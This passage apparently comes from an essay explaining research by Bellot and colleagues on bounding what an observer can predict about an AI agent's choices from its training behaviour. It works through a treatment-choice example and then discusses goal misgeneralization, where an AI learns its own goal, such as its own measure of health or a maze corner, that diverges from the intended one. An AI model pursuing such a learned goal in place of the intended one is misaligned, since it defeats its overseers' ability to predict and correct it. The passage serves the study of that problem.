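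The observed 40% contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the advantage that the AI expects from treatment 1. The other 60% could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The expected advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the training data but would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments.

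With the same success rates, the choice would become predictable if more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. More generally, Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several relevant environments narrows the range. An observer who knows only that the environment has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

These calculations also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose the AI has learned its own measure of health. If a patient who is healthy by the official test is also healthy by the AI's measure at least 90% of the time, the bounds widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If there is no known connection between the two measures, the advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, and the observer can learn nothing about the choice from past behaviour. A search for goal misgeneralization usually starts in this position, because nobody yet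 knows how the agent's goal relates to the intended one.

A candidate goal that has passed tests in new levels can supply the missing connection, but only for environments where it still holds. The 50 mazes support the prediction that B will go to the corner of a similar maze. They are much weaker evidence of what B will do in a maze with two top left corners, one inside the other, or in a building with no corners.
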